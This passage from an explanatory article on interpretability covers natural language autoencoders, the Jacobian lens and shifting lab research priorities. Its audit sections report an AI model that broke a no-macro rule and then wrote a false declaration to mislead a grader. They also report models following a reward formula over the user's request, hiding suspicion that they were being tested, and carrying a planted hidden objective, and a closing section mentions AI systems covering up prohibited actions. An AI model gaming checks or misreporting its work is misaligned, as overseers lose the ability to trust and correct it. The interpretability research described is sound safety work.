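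4. Let the reconstructor turn z into an activation ĥ, and calculate the reward r = −‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions with high rewards, and train the reconstructor to reduce the error. Then return to step 3 with new activations.

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). A description from which the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) gets a reward of −0.08, and one from which it produces (1, 0) gets −0.80, so training makes the verbaliser more likely to write the first. The explained variance was about 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2 and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

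The reward does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early runs without step 2, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while reconstruction improved. To check whether the finished versions used a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

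### Three findings from audits of Claude models

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In four other transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions also referred early on to the language the model later used. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. This is the best confirmation in the audit, because the data exist independently of the NLA. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

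The same model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this, as features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem and outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool. Deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, but the graph doesn't test that interpretation.

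During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model's written output didn't mention a grader. The script is clearly misleading regardless of the descriptions, but the evidence for the motive comes from them.

The researchers could test the NLA's description of a related behaviour in Opus 4.6 by intervening. They asked the model for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They edited the NLA's description of one token, changing "reward" to "penalty", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to the original activation, odd numbers became much more common. A random vector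 had less effect. The edit didn't name an odd number or ask for one, so the result is good evidence that the model was using the information about rewards.

In a similar test on a rhyming couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description didn't change the rhyme at all.

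### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't express. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness in 16% of responses on a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never voiced suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

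These percentages are useful only for comparison. If just one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of responses would count as aware, because each response has 50 descriptions. The method can also miss awareness. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from that part of the response.

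To check the measure, the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The NLA rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the rate on six evaluations, and steering away from it lowered the rate.

Both results would be expected if the NLA measures the model's suspicion, but the verbaliser could also be adding the suspicion itself, since it is a language model that can recognise tests. If an activation represents only "multiple-choice chemistry question", the verbaliser could add that this is probably a benchmark. Realistic wording would remove that clue for the verbaliser as well as the model. Steering may have a similar problem, since it changes the residual stream that supplies the verbaliser's input.

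### When the description goes beyond the activation

NLAs often invent details. In the couplet example, a description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. On a passage about Korean historical records, descriptions named a source that the passage didn't mention. Such errors can persist through training because the reconstructor can still use a wrong name from the right dynasty to roughly locate the activation. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

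Auditors care about the claims NLAs make about what the model is thinking, but these can't be checked by reading the prompt, as claims about the prompt can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. They recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

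SAEs and linear probes have less scope for this kind of invention because each applies a simple calculation to the activation. They also need much less compute to run. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Using an NLA to describe every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Results on the auditing benchmark

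NLAs found the planted objective without its training data. According to Anthropic, an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. SAEs trained on the same general data revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea that connected the behaviours.

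The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. Two choices also favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already found features for reward-model bias, and NLAs from a later layer produced no mentions of reward models. The choice of layer doesn't explain the gap between the tools, because the SAEs came from the same layer, but an auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which they thought the older rules had undervalued.

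When agents could search the documents used in the first stage of training, they often found the fictitious study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced a way of reading words from an activation without using a second language model. The method improves on the logit lens, which multiplies an activation from the middle of the model by the unembedding table, as if the activation came from the last layer. The logit lens often fails in earlier layers, where the model may use different directions for the same concepts.

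The Jacobian lens first estimates how later layers convert these directions. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream h would change the final residual stream, at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here J is a matrix, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the unembedding table. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts is meant to remove effects specific to one context.

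Suppose the final layer represents "spider" along (0, 1) but a middle layer represents it along (1, 0). The logit lens gives the middle-layer activation (1, 0) a "spider" score of 0. If later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), then J does the same, and applying J first gives a score of 1 before the rescaling and softmax.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped the strengths of two of them and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't contain the word "spider", but the word appeared in the lens at middle layers. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

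The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would not be evidence of an intermediate step. The researchers therefore also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers, with a gap of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it computes "8".

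They also found directions for the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each direction into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part produced the predicted answer on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
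| The part that lens directions reproduce | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens directions held at their original strengths | 6% |

The part of the representation that lens directions reproduce accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance but had most of the effect on these questions.

The lens doesn't capture everything the model uses. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" on a Spanish passage, the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. On another task, the model broke lines at about the right length although no character count appeared in the lens. The lens could therefore miss a harmful habit that works in this automatic way. It also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third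 of the model.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor readings. It also uses a less noisy way of working backwards through the network and filters out spurious words. The final lens still has one matrix per layer, and in preliminary results it revealed intermediate concepts more reliably than the original.

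### What outsiders can check

Researchers outside Anthropic can test both tools on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several trained NLAs, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey released code and lenses for the J++ version. Nanda has replicated some of the original lens findings on an open model (reported in the introduction to the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

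Outsiders can't check the audit findings, because they can't inspect the activations of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, or search Anthropic's training data for the mistranslated examples. The planted-objective benchmark also uses a closed model, although another group could plant a similar objective in an open one and compare the same tools. Until someone does, the 12% to 15% figure depends on one company's model, method and grading.

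Goodfire's findings about readable neurons come from research on open models, and testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the findings apply to models with unpublished architectures.

### Why two laboratories changed direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In the approach it calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers start from a safety problem and choose a measurable proxy task to track progress on it. They try simple methods before complicated ones. Nanda and colleagues consider a proxy task worth using only if success at it would convince them that they had made progress on the real problem.

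They give two main reasons for the change. First, AI progress had created new problems and opportunities, and the useful results so far had come from partial understanding, while near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far away. Second, they had come to distrust their measures of progress after working on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how much error was acceptable, and say they learned far more once they tried SAEs on practical tasks, often with poor results. They don't claim that ambitious reverse engineering is useless or should stop.

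Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

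Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems than it used to. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and investigators need to know what led to these incidents.

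### The case for continuing to seek full understanding

The original argument for reverse engineering was that it might help with "anticipating the safety problems of powerful future models" (Elhage et al., 2021, quoted by testingthewaters). Proxy tasks are less suited to this because someone has to know about a problem before designing a task for it.

Cammarata also thinks the goal is more achievable than most people believe. He wants researchers to do "rapid normal science on the network itself", studying neurons and circuits directly and using many AI agents to test explanations. On this view, the disappointing results with SAEs are a reason to stop replacing the network with a learned dictionary, but researchers should still try to understand the network.

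A commenter on the DeepMind post objects more broadly that important scientific contributions "are often driven by open-ended curiosity", and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce risk substantially without a deep theory of intelligence.

Cammarata's argument is a better answer to DeepMind's reasons than to Anthropic's. If neurons are readable, the failures of SAEs are weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible. But Lindsey's case depends mainly on how soon the work will help, because auditors need to investigate misbehaviour in models that people are already using. Even if neurons are readable, the work may not help soon enough.
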